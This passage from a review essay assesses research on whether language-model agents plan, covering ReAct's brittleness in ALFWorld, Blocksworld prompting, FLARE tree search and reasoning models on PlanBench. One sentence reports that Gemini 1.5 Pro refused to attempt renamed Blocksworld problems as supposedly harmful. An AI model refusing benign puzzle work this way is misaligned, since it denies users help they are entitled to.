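Every model's success rate fell to between 0% and 6.6% when both examples came from another task type. Bhambri and colleagues consider this their key result, because the task types share up to 80% of their actions. Someone who has watched two people heat food and put it on a table should have little trouble putting a book on a shelf. Moving the thoughts to the start did not solve the problem. With that change, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 46.6% with matching examples but only 10.4% when both examples came from another type.

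The agents often needed only one example that matched the task. With six examples, one for each task type, scores stayed close to those of ordinary ReAct, so the agents could use the relevant example among five others. The researchers put the matching example last, the position that worked best for GPT-3.5-Turbo. When only one of the two examples matched, GPT-3.5-Instruct lost almost two thirds of its score, but GPT-3.5-Turbo was unaffected and Claude did slightly better than before.

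There is a problem with the collapse to single digits, however. The prompt consists of a sentence telling the model to interact with a household, the two examples and the new task. It does not list the available commands, so the model can learn their wording only from the examples. Bhambri and colleagues paired the task types as follows:

| New task | Examples shown | Command missing from the examples |
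|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | Examine an object under a lamp | put |
| Clean it first | Cool it first | clean |
| Heat it first | Put an object somewhere | heat |
| Cool it first | Place two objects | cool |
| Examine it under a lamp | Clean it first | use (the lamp) |
| Place two objects | Heat it first | none |

In five of the six pairings, the agent has to use a command it has never seen. If it guesses the wording wrong, the simulator only replies "Nothing happens". In the record of the pencil task for this condition, the agent finds the pencil, goes from shelf to shelf, and writes that it cannot find a place to put it, as one would expect if it didn't know how to phrase the command. The ordinary ReAct agent got stuck similarly on the same task despite having seen the command, so missing vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. But the test does not distinguish an agent that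 cannot transfer a skill from one that was never told how to type the command. Listing the commands at the top of the prompt would have made that distinction possible.

Two smaller experiments avoid this problem. In the first, the prompt gave GPT-3.5-Instruct examples of placing one object, but the task was to place two, and the success rate fell from 52% to 9%. In the second, the examples showed how to heat an object and put it somewhere, but the task was to put an object somewhere without heating it, and the rate fell from 18% to 0%. In both experiments, the examples contained every command the agent needed, and the new task either repeated the example task or was part of it. These results are the best evidence for the view that the agents imitate their examples.

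Even here the size of the drop is uncertain, because Bhambri and colleagues do not specify whether the 52% is the score for placing two objects with matching examples or for placing one. If it is for placing one, the harder task explains some of the drop. PaLM, the model in the original ReAct experiments, averaged 65% on placing one object and 24% on placing two, with matching examples both times.

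A stricter definition of imitation helps explain why repetition should be so hard for an imitator. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching as swapping one fragment of an input for another that has led to the same results in the same contexts. Replacing a spray bottle with a soap bottle is such a swap, but going back for a second bottle is not, because nothing in the one-object example corresponds to it. They developed the definition for small models that they trained from scratch on artificial tasks, so it helps to state the claim about ReAct but is not evidence for it.

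The prompt printed in the paper for the synonym test contains an error. Somebody evidently replaced "pen" with "ballpointpen" even inside other words, which turned the command "open refrigerator 1" into "oballpointpen refrigerator 1". An agent that copies such a command can't open anything. "Potato" became "saucepanato" in the same way. The error matters because this test looks like the most striking demonstration of brittleness, with GPT-3.5-Turbo's score falling from 27.6% to 1.6% when synonyms such as "refrigerator" replaced words such as "fridge".

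An agent that copies a nonsensical command is, in a sense, a clear example of imitation. But the experiment does not show how the models handle synonyms. GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude lost only 3 and 7 points with the garbled text, so they must have relied on more than the exact words of the examples.

The other two changes had mixed effects. Examples in which the agent goes straight to the object doubled the scores of both GPT-4 versions and lowered those of the other three models. A new goal location with pointless repeats lowered Claude's score by 10 points. Bhambri and colleagues call this a severe impact, but it is a difference of six games out of 60 and could easily be chance.

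In the original paper, Yao and colleagues wrote that ReAct generalises well to new task instances and is robust to the choice of prompt. By this they meant new games of a familiar type, and different selections from three examples of that type. Bhambri and colleagues tested a broader kind of generalisation. Their results do not contradict the narrower claim, but they show how little it covers. Anyone who wants to use ReAct prompting for a new kind of task may have to write an example of that task first.

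### Output format and the missing WebShop scores

Several of the scores depend on whether the model's output had the right format. GPT-4o, the newest OpenAI model tested, solved no ALFWorld games in any condition, including Act-only. The simulator accepts only bare commands, but GPT-4o explained why its last action had failed or justified the next one before giving it. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a program to extract the commands, so that all models would face the same requirements. The small open model Llama-3.1-8B also scored zero, because it kept repeating incorrect actions.

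The researchers made an exception for Claude because all three sizes of Claude 3 scored zero with the original prompt. They added an instruction to give one action at a time, be concise and always start with the action. Opus then reached the scores in the tables. When they gave the same instruction to GPT-3.5-Turbo, its success rate dropped to 1%.

Bhambri and colleagues rightly regard this as another sign that prompting is brittle, but that brittleness also weakens their own comparisons. If a few sentences about formatting can move a model from zero to over 50%, or from 28% to 1%, then a difference of 10 or 20 points between two prompts may have little to do with reasoning or imitation. The instruction could also have discouraged Claude from writing thoughts by asking for no extra information.

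The WebShop results raise the same concern. Yao and colleagues had reported success rates of 40% for ReAct and 30.1% for Act-only. In the later study, ReAct never scored above 7.2%, and Act-only scored between 1.1% and 8%. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their 500 instructions may have had less in common with the example in the prompt because they were chosen at random. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the original experiment also used a single example for 500 shopping instructions, which can't all have resembled it. GPT-3, an older model than any in the later study, had scored 35.8% with the original code.

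A fault in the set-up, or models that no longer produce the expected format, would explain these numbers at least as well. Whatever the cause, scores this low leave almost no room for one prompt to do worse than another. GPT-3.5-Turbo made the right purchase 1.04% of the time with ReAct and 1.52% with placebo thoughts, but we can't learn anything about the value of thoughts from that comparison.

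ALFWorld shows a similar gap. GPT-3 solved 78.4% of the games in the original tests, far more than any of the newer models did with ReAct. Bhambri and colleagues take this as a sign that ReAct does not carry over to newer models. They may be right. The cause could be poor reasoning or chatty output, which hardly matters to people choosing a method but matters a great deal when judging whether ReAct agents plan.

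Finally, the researchers ran their experiments between April and September 2024 on models released in 2023 and 2024, which are now old. The results are evidence about how those models used examples, and newer models may be better at working out an unfamiliar task from a loosely related one.

### Worked examples in Blocksworld

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), from the same group, tested how reasoning in examples carries over to new problems, without the complications of ALFWorld. The researchers had models write complete plans for Blocksworld problems. They translated each answer into PDDL and checked it with VAL, so a model did not fail merely for wording an action differently.

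The main test used one of the easiest kinds of planning problem. All blocks start on the table, and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The model only has to find the bottom block and then add the others one by one. The prompts ranged from very general to very specific, and most of the examples that included reasoning described a procedure that would solve every test problem if the model followed it. The table shows the percentage of the 261 problems that each model solved.

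| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| No examples, with "let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Mixed Blocksworld examples, no reasoning | 13.7 | 16.4 | 6.1 |
| Reasoning about preconditions and effects, usable in any domain | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Procedure for any Blocksworld problem | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Stacking examples, no reasoning | 18.0 | 15.7 | 8.8 |
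| Procedure for stacking only | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

GPT-4's score rose from 3.8% without examples to 59.3% when the prompt included written reasoning that followed the stacking procedure. Examples of the same stacking problems without reasoning raised it only to 8.8%, which suggests that the content of the reasoning in a prompt matters.

Stechly and colleagues emphasise that only the most specific prompt keeps anywhere near the full improvement. Their figures don't quite support this. The procedure for any Blocksworld problem, which takes all the stacks apart and then builds the required ones, brought GPT-4 to 51.3%, and Claude did considerably better with it than with the narrower procedure. The models failed with the most general prompt, whose example lists the state before and after each action and explains why the action is possible. They could apply a procedure for the domain but could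 not work one out from the rules the way a planner does.

The evidence on length is stronger. The stacking examples had two or three blocks, and the test problems had three to twenty. Accuracy dropped sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew. A person who understands how to stack three blocks can also stack twenty. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every problem.

Stechly and colleagues used arithmetic to test whether models understand the procedure but make more slips in longer problems. They built long expressions out of operations on single digits, first checking that every model they tried got all 118 possible operations right. GPT-4-Turbo still failed increasingly often as the expressions became longer. Accumulated errors in the individual operations therefore can't explain the decline, although the model could still have miscopied the expression or lost its place.

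In another task, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words. When the prompt included reasoning, its answers to longer lists tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues see this as a sign that the examples changed the style of the answers without teaching the method. The model handled longer problems well only in a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips. GPT-4-Turbo solved every problem of up to four steps, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps.

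The Blocksworld results most closely resemble those of the ReAct agent that learned to place one object but could not place two. In both studies, the model had an example that contained everything it needed, but it failed when it had to repeat the same steps more times. The Blocksworld experiments do not depend on a simulator's exact commands, so they make it less likely that formatting alone explains the ALFWorld result. However, they do not test ReAct itself, because the models received no observations while they worked.

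### A newer model on ALFWorld

Researchers still use ReAct as a baseline, so some results exist for newer models. Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026) ran it on the 134 ALFWorld test games in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, using Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. ReAct solved 61% of the games, more than any ReAct score in the study by Bhambri and colleagues but less than PaLM's best run in 2022 (71%).

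Comparing ReAct with other methods on the same model is more revealing. ReCAP breaks the task into nested subtasks and can go back when one fails. Li and colleagues' GiG keeps a map of the objects the agent has seen and warns the agent when it returns to an earlier state.

| Task type | ReAct | ReCAP | GiG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Clean it first | 55 | 84 | 90 |
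| Heat it first | 57 | 96 | 96 |
| Cool it first | 38 | 90 | 100 |
| Examine it under a lamp | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Place two objects | 41 | 65 | 100 |
| All games | 61 | 89 | 97 |

With ReAct, the model almost always put one object in its place, but it placed two only 41% of the time. Older models had the same weakness. With GiG, the same model succeeded on 100% of the two-object tasks, so it could choose the right actions when it had a better record of the situation. With ReAct, it may therefore have failed because it lost track of what it had already done, not because it was copying a one-object routine.

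Li and colleagues could not obtain ReAct scores for two other models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, because both kept producing commands that ALFWorld did not recognise. On Robotouille, a simulated kitchen where the agent prepares dishes in up to 63 steps, Gemini completed 92% of the tasks with ReAct, as many as with GiG. So a model can fail completely in one text game because of its output format and still do very well in another with the same method.

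Li and colleagues were comparing ways of organising an agent's memory, so they did not include an Act-only condition. Their scores measure how well ReAct agents now perform, but not how much the thoughts or any examples in the prompt contribute. To find out, someone would have to repeat the tests by Bhambri and colleagues on a current model, with a list of valid commands in every prompt and a program that tolerates differences in format.

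## The case that choosing one step at a time is not planning

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that language models reasoning step by step follow a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the best immediate score. An agent with such a policy could choose badly even if it understood its task perfectly and did not rely on its prompt examples. In the researchers' view, better reasoning at each step cannot turn a greedy policy into planning.

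They do not object to acting one step at a time in itself. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that write a complete plan before executing it from agents that alternate between choosing and acting, and describes both as planning, with different horizons. FLARE, the method Wang and colleagues propose, also carries out a single action before it reconsiders, but before picking that action it compares the futures that the available actions would lead to.

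### Greedy choice and lookahead

The formal argument concerns deterministic environments, where action a in state s always leads to the same next state, T(s, a). Each step pays a reward r̂, and the return R of a run is the sum of its rewards over H steps, the horizon. Wang and colleagues define the greedy policy as

π(s) = arg max over a of r̂(s, a, T(s, a)),

which means that it takes the action with the highest next reward.

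Suppose a shopping agent is viewing a product that meets two of four requirements. As in WebShop, a purchase ends the episode, and the reward is the fraction of requirements the product meets. The agent can buy this product now or open the page of a second product that meets all four.

| First action | Reward now | Best reward at the next step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first product | 0.5 | 0 (the episode is over) | 0.5 |
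| Open the second product | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The greedy policy buys the first product immediately because 0.5 is more than 0, and then it can no longer buy the better one. An agent that adds up two rewards compares 0.5 with 1 and opens the second product. If the later reward were 100 instead of 1, the greedy policy would still buy the first product and get 99.5 less than it could have.

Wang and colleagues generalise this in three propositions. They replace the next reward with a score û(s, a), which can be any measure that ranks the actions available now, such as their plausibility according to the model.

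According to the first proposition, greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. If û(s, a) > û(s, b), then for any horizon H ≥ 2 and any M > 0 there is an environment in which the greedy policy gets R = 0, while the best policy gets at least M. In the environment constructed for the proof, neither action gives an immediate reward, but a leads to a dead end and b leads to a state where the next step gives a reward of M.

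The second proposition is about beam search, which keeps the B partial runs with the highest total score so far, Σû. For every B, there is an environment in which beam search drops the best run after the first step. The proof gives the first action of that run a score of 0 and adds B + 1 decoy actions with a score of 1, so decoys fill the beam.

The third proposition is that lookahead can succeed where both of these fail. A lookahead policy uses the true transition function T to simulate each action and what follows for up to k steps, then adds up the rewards. In the environment from the first proof, it compares 0 + 0 for a with 0 + M for b, and chooses b.

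Wang and colleagues prove that lookahead also has a worst case, in which an agent that looks k steps ahead falls short of the best return by at least R_max × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋, where H is the number of steps in the task and R_max is the largest reward for a single step. On a task of 21 steps, an agent that looks three steps ahead could miss five such rewards, each one step beyond what it simulated.

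### How much the propositions establish

The proofs don't quite match the definition of greedy choice they are supposed to support. In the first proof's environment, both first actions give a reward of 0, so an agent that ranks them by their true next reward scores them equally. It reaches the dead end only if some other score breaks the tie in favor of the action that leads there.

The paper also counts lookahead steps in two ways. In the proof of the third proposition, lookahead with k = 1 adds up two rewards, but the appendix defines k = 1 as covering only one. Under the appendix's definition, one-step lookahead ranks actions by their true next reward, which makes it the same as the greedy policy and removes the separation between them.

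The argument works if the dead-end action instead gives a reward of 1 immediately and −1 at the next step. An agent that greedily maximizes the true next reward then takes that action and ends with 0, whereas an agent that adds up two rewards compares 1 − 1 with 0 + M and takes the other branch. Greedy choice can therefore be arbitrarily worse than looking one reward further, although the published proof does not show this for the true next reward.

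All three propositions are worst-case results. They fix the score first and then construct an environment in which following that score leads the agent to choose badly, so they don't show how common such environments are. A language model's score also doesn't have to stay fixed, because the model can rank the same actions differently when the description of its situation changes.

A score can also include later rewards. Let Q*(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s plus the best return available afterwards. In the shopping example, Q* is 0.5 for buying the first product and 1 for opening the second. An agent that greedily takes the action with the highest Q* always does as well as possible, without simulating anything. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to approximate these values.

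Wang and colleagues call this offline planning and object that the agent can't revise its early commitments while it acts. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) draws a related distinction between simulating outcomes and relying on values stored during learning. Both can produce the same sensible choice, so good long-term decisions alone don't show that an agent looked ahead.

The argument's most doubtful premise is that written reasoning is greedy. A ReAct agent chooses its action based on the context and its latest thought, and that thought can include lookahead. The shopping agent might write that buying now would end the search and that the second product could be a better match. "Open the second product" would then be the most plausible next line because the agent had compared the possible outcomes of two actions.

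Whether ReAct agents compare the consequences of different actions before choosing one is an empirical question. The household examples that Yao and colleagues wrote do little to encourage this, since none of the four purposes of the thoughts in those examples involves such a comparison.

Lookahead in words also works only over a limited number of steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied tasks in which a model must track an exact state through a series of operations, and a single slip makes the answer wrong. Accuracy fell from 78% at 10 steps to 34% at 30 and below 10% at 50. Models this accurate at 10 steps should manage a choice like the one in the shopping example, but not a 50-step plan worked out entirely in text.

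### Traps in a knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues tested how much harm greedy choice does in practice, using questions about a knowledge graph, a network of entities linked by relations. To find the home country of a film's director, for example, an agent could follow one link from the film to the director and another from the director to the country. Each question came with a part of the graph containing at least one path to the answer. The agent could see where each link led, so missing information could not explain its failures.

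They compared three strategies, using the small open model Llama 3.1 8B by default. The single-step agent took the link with the best immediate score, beam search kept eight partial paths, and the lookahead agent simulated two steps for each link before choosing.

The researchers also labelled certain first steps as "myopic traps". A trap ranks among the best links by immediate score but leads somewhere much worse than another available link does, such as a part of the graph from which the agent can't reach the answer. The table gives averages over three sets of questions and includes FLARE.

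| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

In another test, Wang and colleagues chose the first step for the agent. All the strategies performed equally well when that step was correct, and all failed when it was a trap. The researchers conclude that early short-sighted choices are the main cause of failure on long tasks.

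This is good evidence that the first step matters, but some of the result follows from how the researchers defined a trap. They picked traps partly for their high immediate scores, so an agent that chooses by immediate score will take many of them. If a trap cuts the agent off from the answer, no strategy could succeed after that. The equal performance after a correct first step also suggests that greedy choice was adequate for the rest of the path. These paths were short, typically one or two links in the easiest set and two to four in a harder one.

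The trap rates are also hard to reconcile with the overall scores. On WebQSP, the easiest set, beam search took a trap 69.9% of the time, yet it answered at least 77% of the questions correctly with every model tested. Either the trap rates apply only to a harder subset of the questions, or taking a trap prevents a correct answer less often than the forced-choice test suggests.

More importantly for the dispute over ReAct, the single-step agent was greedy by design, so the experiment measures how much greedy choice hurts performance but doesn't test whether an agent free to write thoughts would choose greedily.

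### How FLARE works and how much it helps

FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation) uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method developed for game-playing programs. Before each action, it runs 16 simulations of up to three steps each. The language model proposes at most eight actions in any state and scores each simulated path as a whole by comparing it with others.

FLARE then passes that score back to every action on the path. An action's value, Q(s, a), is the average score of all the simulated paths that included it. After the last simulation, FLARE carries out the action with the highest value and starts again from the new state. It discards the rest of the best path because the scores are unreliable and a later simulation may correct an early mistake.

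To decide which action to simulate next, FLARE picks the one with the highest

Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)),

where N(s) counts the simulations that have passed through the state, N(s, a) counts those that took the action, and c is 1.4. Suppose that three simulations of action b averaged 0.8 and two of action a averaged 0.3. The formula gives b about 1.69 and a about 1.33. An action that FLARE hasn't tried yet, with a starting value of 0, gets 1.78 and therefore goes next. The formula thus favours promising actions without ignoring untested ones.

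The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CWQ, a set of complex questions, when the agents used the Think-on-Graph framework. The last column gives FLARE's average gain over single-step choice across three question sets and two frameworks.

| Model | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE | Average gain from FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 11.3 |
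| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.5 | 53.7 | 56.5 | 63.2 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.9 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 69.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 73.6 | 12.0 |

The gains are very similar across models, so within this range a larger model did not make the search less useful. The 8-billion-parameter Llama with FLARE beat GPT-4o choosing one step at a time in five of the six comparisons and came within 0.1 points in the other. All four models are now old, and none is a reasoning model.

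Some of the gain may not come from lookahead. Beam search, which doesn't look ahead, also beat single-step choice for every model. On GrailQA, the third question set, it did slightly better than shallow lookahead for all four models when they used Think-on-Graph. FLARE also has the model compare whole paths instead of adding up scores for single steps, and Wang and colleagues did not separate the effect of this better evaluation from that of simulating further ahead.

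FLARE uses more computation per decision, but that alone doesn't explain its advantage. As the researchers raised the token budget, beam search and lookahead levelled off well below FLARE, which kept improving.

Wang and colleagues also tested FLARE in ALFWorld, on 200 household tasks with GPT-4o mini as the main model. ReAct alone succeeded on 61.3% and ReAct with beam search on 66.7%. Tree search that committed to its whole chosen path reached 73.5%, and FLARE, which commits to one action at a time, reached 77.8%. These results come closest to testing ReAct itself, and they suggest that search helps in a way that ReAct's thoughts do not. But Wang and colleagues do not explain how an agent can simulate opening a cabinet when it doesn't know what is inside.

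In the same comparison, a policy trained by reinforcement learning that thinks before it acts reached 77.4%, less than half a percentage point behind FLARE. Wang and colleagues credit this policy with partial lookahead and conclude that coherent behaviour on long tasks requires explicit planning mechanisms. The result fits the opposite reading at least as well, that training can give a model most of what an external search provides.

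### Other search methods

Several earlier methods also added search to language models. In Tree of Thoughts (2023), whose first author is again Shunyu Yao, the model writes several possible next thoughts, evaluates them, and goes back when a branch looks bad. RAP, or "Reasoning via Planning" (2023), uses Monte Carlo tree search, and the model predicts the state each step would lead to. LATS, or Language Agent Tree Search (2024), applies Monte Carlo tree search to an agent's actions, using feedback from the environment and the model's reflections on its failures.

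In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting answered 38.8% of the CWQ questions correctly, Tree of Thoughts 64.3%, RAP 68.2% and LATS 70.3%. FLARE scored 73.6% or 78.8%, depending on the framework. But the framework around the search seems to matter as much as the search. On GrailQA, LATS scored 58.1%, while GPT-4o choosing one step at a time with Think-on-Graph scored 79.1%.

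Search also depends on good predictions. The third proposition assumes that the agent knows the true transition function, which is realistic in a knowledge graph with visible links but not in an unfamiliar house. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) had language models simulate the results of actions in partially observable games. Tree of Thoughts earned less reward than ReAct in four of five settings, including all three ALFWorld tasks in the main comparison (1.0 against 12.6 on the first). In some of the paper's tests, lookahead without guidance made an agent perform worse.

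Their own agent collects short facts after each episode, such as the position of a hole in a frozen lake, and uses them to make its simulations more accurate. It earned the highest average reward in all five settings, though the margins of error were wide. On two of the three ALFWorld tasks, a ReAct agent given the facts but no lookahead did worse than plain ReAct. This suggests that in ALFWorld the benefit came from combining the facts with lookahead. An agent that predicts its environment badly may do better to take one step and look at the result, as ReAct does.

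### Judging an action and knowing what is reachable

If local judgement and longer-range planning are separate skills, a model could improve at one without improving at the other. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern on ACPBench Hard, a benchmark of 1,040 questions about PDDL planning problems. The questions are divided into eight types, each testing one part of planning.

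Some questions are local, such as which actions are possible now, what a given action would change, or where a plan goes wrong. Others concern everything that could happen later, such as whether a fact can ever become true or which facts are landmarks. A landmark is a fact that must hold at some point in every valid plan. In the three-block problem, where B has to move from the table onto C, "holding B" is a landmark.

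Huang and colleagues tested 11 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models answered directly, with chain-of-thought reasoning, or as agents that kept notes in files. The researchers then used item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers hidden abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers. With a single ability θ and a question of difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With two abilities that can't replace each other, it is

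σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

For example, if a model's first ability exceeds the difficulty by 2 but its second falls short by 2, its chance of success is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 11%. If strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other, the chance would be 50%.

This two-ability model fitted the answers best by the researchers' main criteria. They call the first ability operational reasoning, because it matters most for the local questions, and the second structural enumeration, because it matters most for questions about reachability and landmarks. In the Qwen3.5 models, size had an estimated effect of 4.34 on operational reasoning and 0.07 on structural enumeration. Chain-of-thought reasoning raised operational reasoning by 1.81 and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39. Keeping notes in files did not help structural enumeration either.

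The evidence for exactly two abilities is weaker than it looks. The two-ability model correctly predicted 86.1% of the answers held back from the fitting, and the single-ability model 84.7%. The two-ability model also had the better BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily in larger samples. But the published BIC values correspond to a sample size of nine, when there were 1,040 questions. With a sample size of ten or more, BIC would favour a single ability.

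An experiment with Qwen3.5-27B gives more direct evidence. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the model answered 56.9% of the reachability questions correctly. It answered 70.0% correctly when given a complete list of reachable facts, but only 35.4% when it had to write a program to produce the list, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. On landmark questions, the supplied list did not help (52.3% with it, 53.8% without), while notes from earlier attempts raised the score to 65.4%. The questions grouped under the second ability may therefore require different skills.

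These results partly support Wang and colleagues, because more reasoning did not improve every part of planning. But the two studies divide planning differently. To look two steps ahead, an agent has to predict the state after one action and then after another. Predicting what an action changes is part of Huang and colleagues' first ability, which improves with scale and reasoning, and Qwen3.5-27B got 76% of those questions right. A model can therefore get better at short lookahead while remaining poor at listing everything that is reachable. Huang and colleagues tested no large proprietary models and note that such models might behave differently.

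### Targets inside the model

A model might also prepare for a later step without writing anything about it. Since 2025, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have found cases of this in ordinary text. The best-known is a rhyming couplet by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) recounts that researchers found an internal representation of "rabbit" that influenced both the final word and the words leading up to it. Altering the representation changed both.

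Hanna and Ameisen define planning without written thoughts by two effects. A representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word, and it must also shape the text before the word so that the word fits. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar two-part test. Reading a future word from the model's internal state is not enough to show planning, because output can be predictable without being planned, as when a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6.

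Hanna and Ameisen applied their definition to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over the more common "a", a model needs information about the next noun. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably. Switching off its internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, which is causal evidence that the expected noun influenced the choice of article. In rhyming couplets, the Qwen models often settled on a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it.

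Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar gap between the information a model holds and the information it uses. In the larger models of three families, they could predict the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever did. Those two models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they generated the rhyming word.

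A model that looks ahead should also hold information about alternatives it does not choose. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models hold more information about correct branches they did not take than about unrelated decoys. For one model, the ratio was 7.6 on short problems but only 1.45 on long ones. Sion looked for unchosen routes in a setting that ruled out several ways of guessing them, and identified the right one 52.1% of the time, which is about chance. Sion notes that failing to find the information does not show that it is absent.

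The couplet and "accountant" results suggest that a model can produce text one piece at a time without judging each piece only locally. A later target can shape earlier output even when no written thought mentions it. But the target in these experiments was a word, usually only a few words away, in a text that the model alone was writing. An agent in a kitchen also has to predict how its actions will affect the kitchen, which neither experiment tested.

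## The case that trained reasoning models can now plan

Neither Yao and colleagues nor Bhambri and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are language models that learn, usually through reinforcement learning, to write long intermediate text before they answer. Typically, the model attempts many problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes outputs like those that ended in correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first well-known example.

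Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) argue in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that the best reasoning models can now plan in the strict sense. On new problems from a planning competition, one model solved more of them than the classical planners that had won the competition, whereas a few years earlier language models had failed on problems with five blocks.

### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

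*PlanBench* comes from the Arizona State University group that later criticised ReAct. Its basic test has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. In early experiments reported in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 and InstructGPT solved none of the five-block problems, and none of their correct plans had more than eight steps. Kambhampati, a member of the group, wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that nothing about the training or use of language models suggested they could do any kind of principled reasoning.

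Later models did much better on ordinary Blocksworld, so a second version, Mystery Blocksworld, became more informative. It has the same problems with the names changed. The new names below appear in a transcript reprinted in *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how people interpret the text that reasoning models write.

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
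| Pick up x | Attack x |
| Put down x | Succumb x |
| Stack x on y | Overcome x from y |
| Unstack x from y | Feast x from y |
| x is clear | Province x |
| x is on the table | Planet x |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| Holding x | Pain x |
| x is on y | x craves y |

In the transcript, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has to make c crave a. It plans to feast d from c, succumb d, attack c and overcome c from a. In the original blocks problem, this means taking block d off block c, putting d on the table, picking up c and stacking it on a. The rules specify which facts each action requires and changes, so a patient reader could find this plan without guessing that the problem is about blocks.

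Renaming does not affect a classical planner, which ignores what the names mean. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested ten language models of the older kind on ordinary and renamed problems. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but no model solved as many as 5% of the renamed ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt the renamed problems on the grounds that an answer would be harmful. A model working from the stated rules should have done about equally well on both versions. Valmeekam and colleagues took the gap as a sign that these models mostly retrieve something similar to what they have seen before.

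### The tests of o1

The Arizona group wrote *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) a week after the release of o1-preview and treated the model as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model". The fuller evaluation by Valmeekam and colleagues also covered o1-mini, a smaller version. The table gives the percentage of problems solved without any examples in the prompt. Logistics problems involve delivering packages, and Sokoban problems involve pushing boxes onto target squares in a cramped grid.

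| Test | Problems | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 97.8 | 56.6 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 600 | 52.8 | 19.1 |
| Blocksworld, random strings as names | 600 | 37.3 | 3.5 |
| Logistics | 200 | 94 | – |
| Logistics, random strings as names | 200 | 52 | – |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | 23.6 | 0.9 |
| Sokoban | 55 | 12.7 | 10.9 |

The researchers added the random strings in case the Mystery names had appeared in o1's training data. Earlier models had scored zero on such problems, so 37.3% was a real advance. o1-preview also didn't depend on an example in the prompt, and it did worse on Mystery Blocksworld with one (41.6%) than without.

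But o1-preview's results still depended heavily on the names and on the length of the plan. The larger Blocksworld problems need at least 20 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. It also had trouble recognising when no plan exists. The researchers made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory requirement to the goal. The model identified 27% as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19% and gave a full but invalid plan for the other 54%. When the names were random strings, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

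Valmeekam and colleagues described earlier language models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner whose gains were neither general nor robust, which was a fair summary at the time.

### New problems from a planning competition

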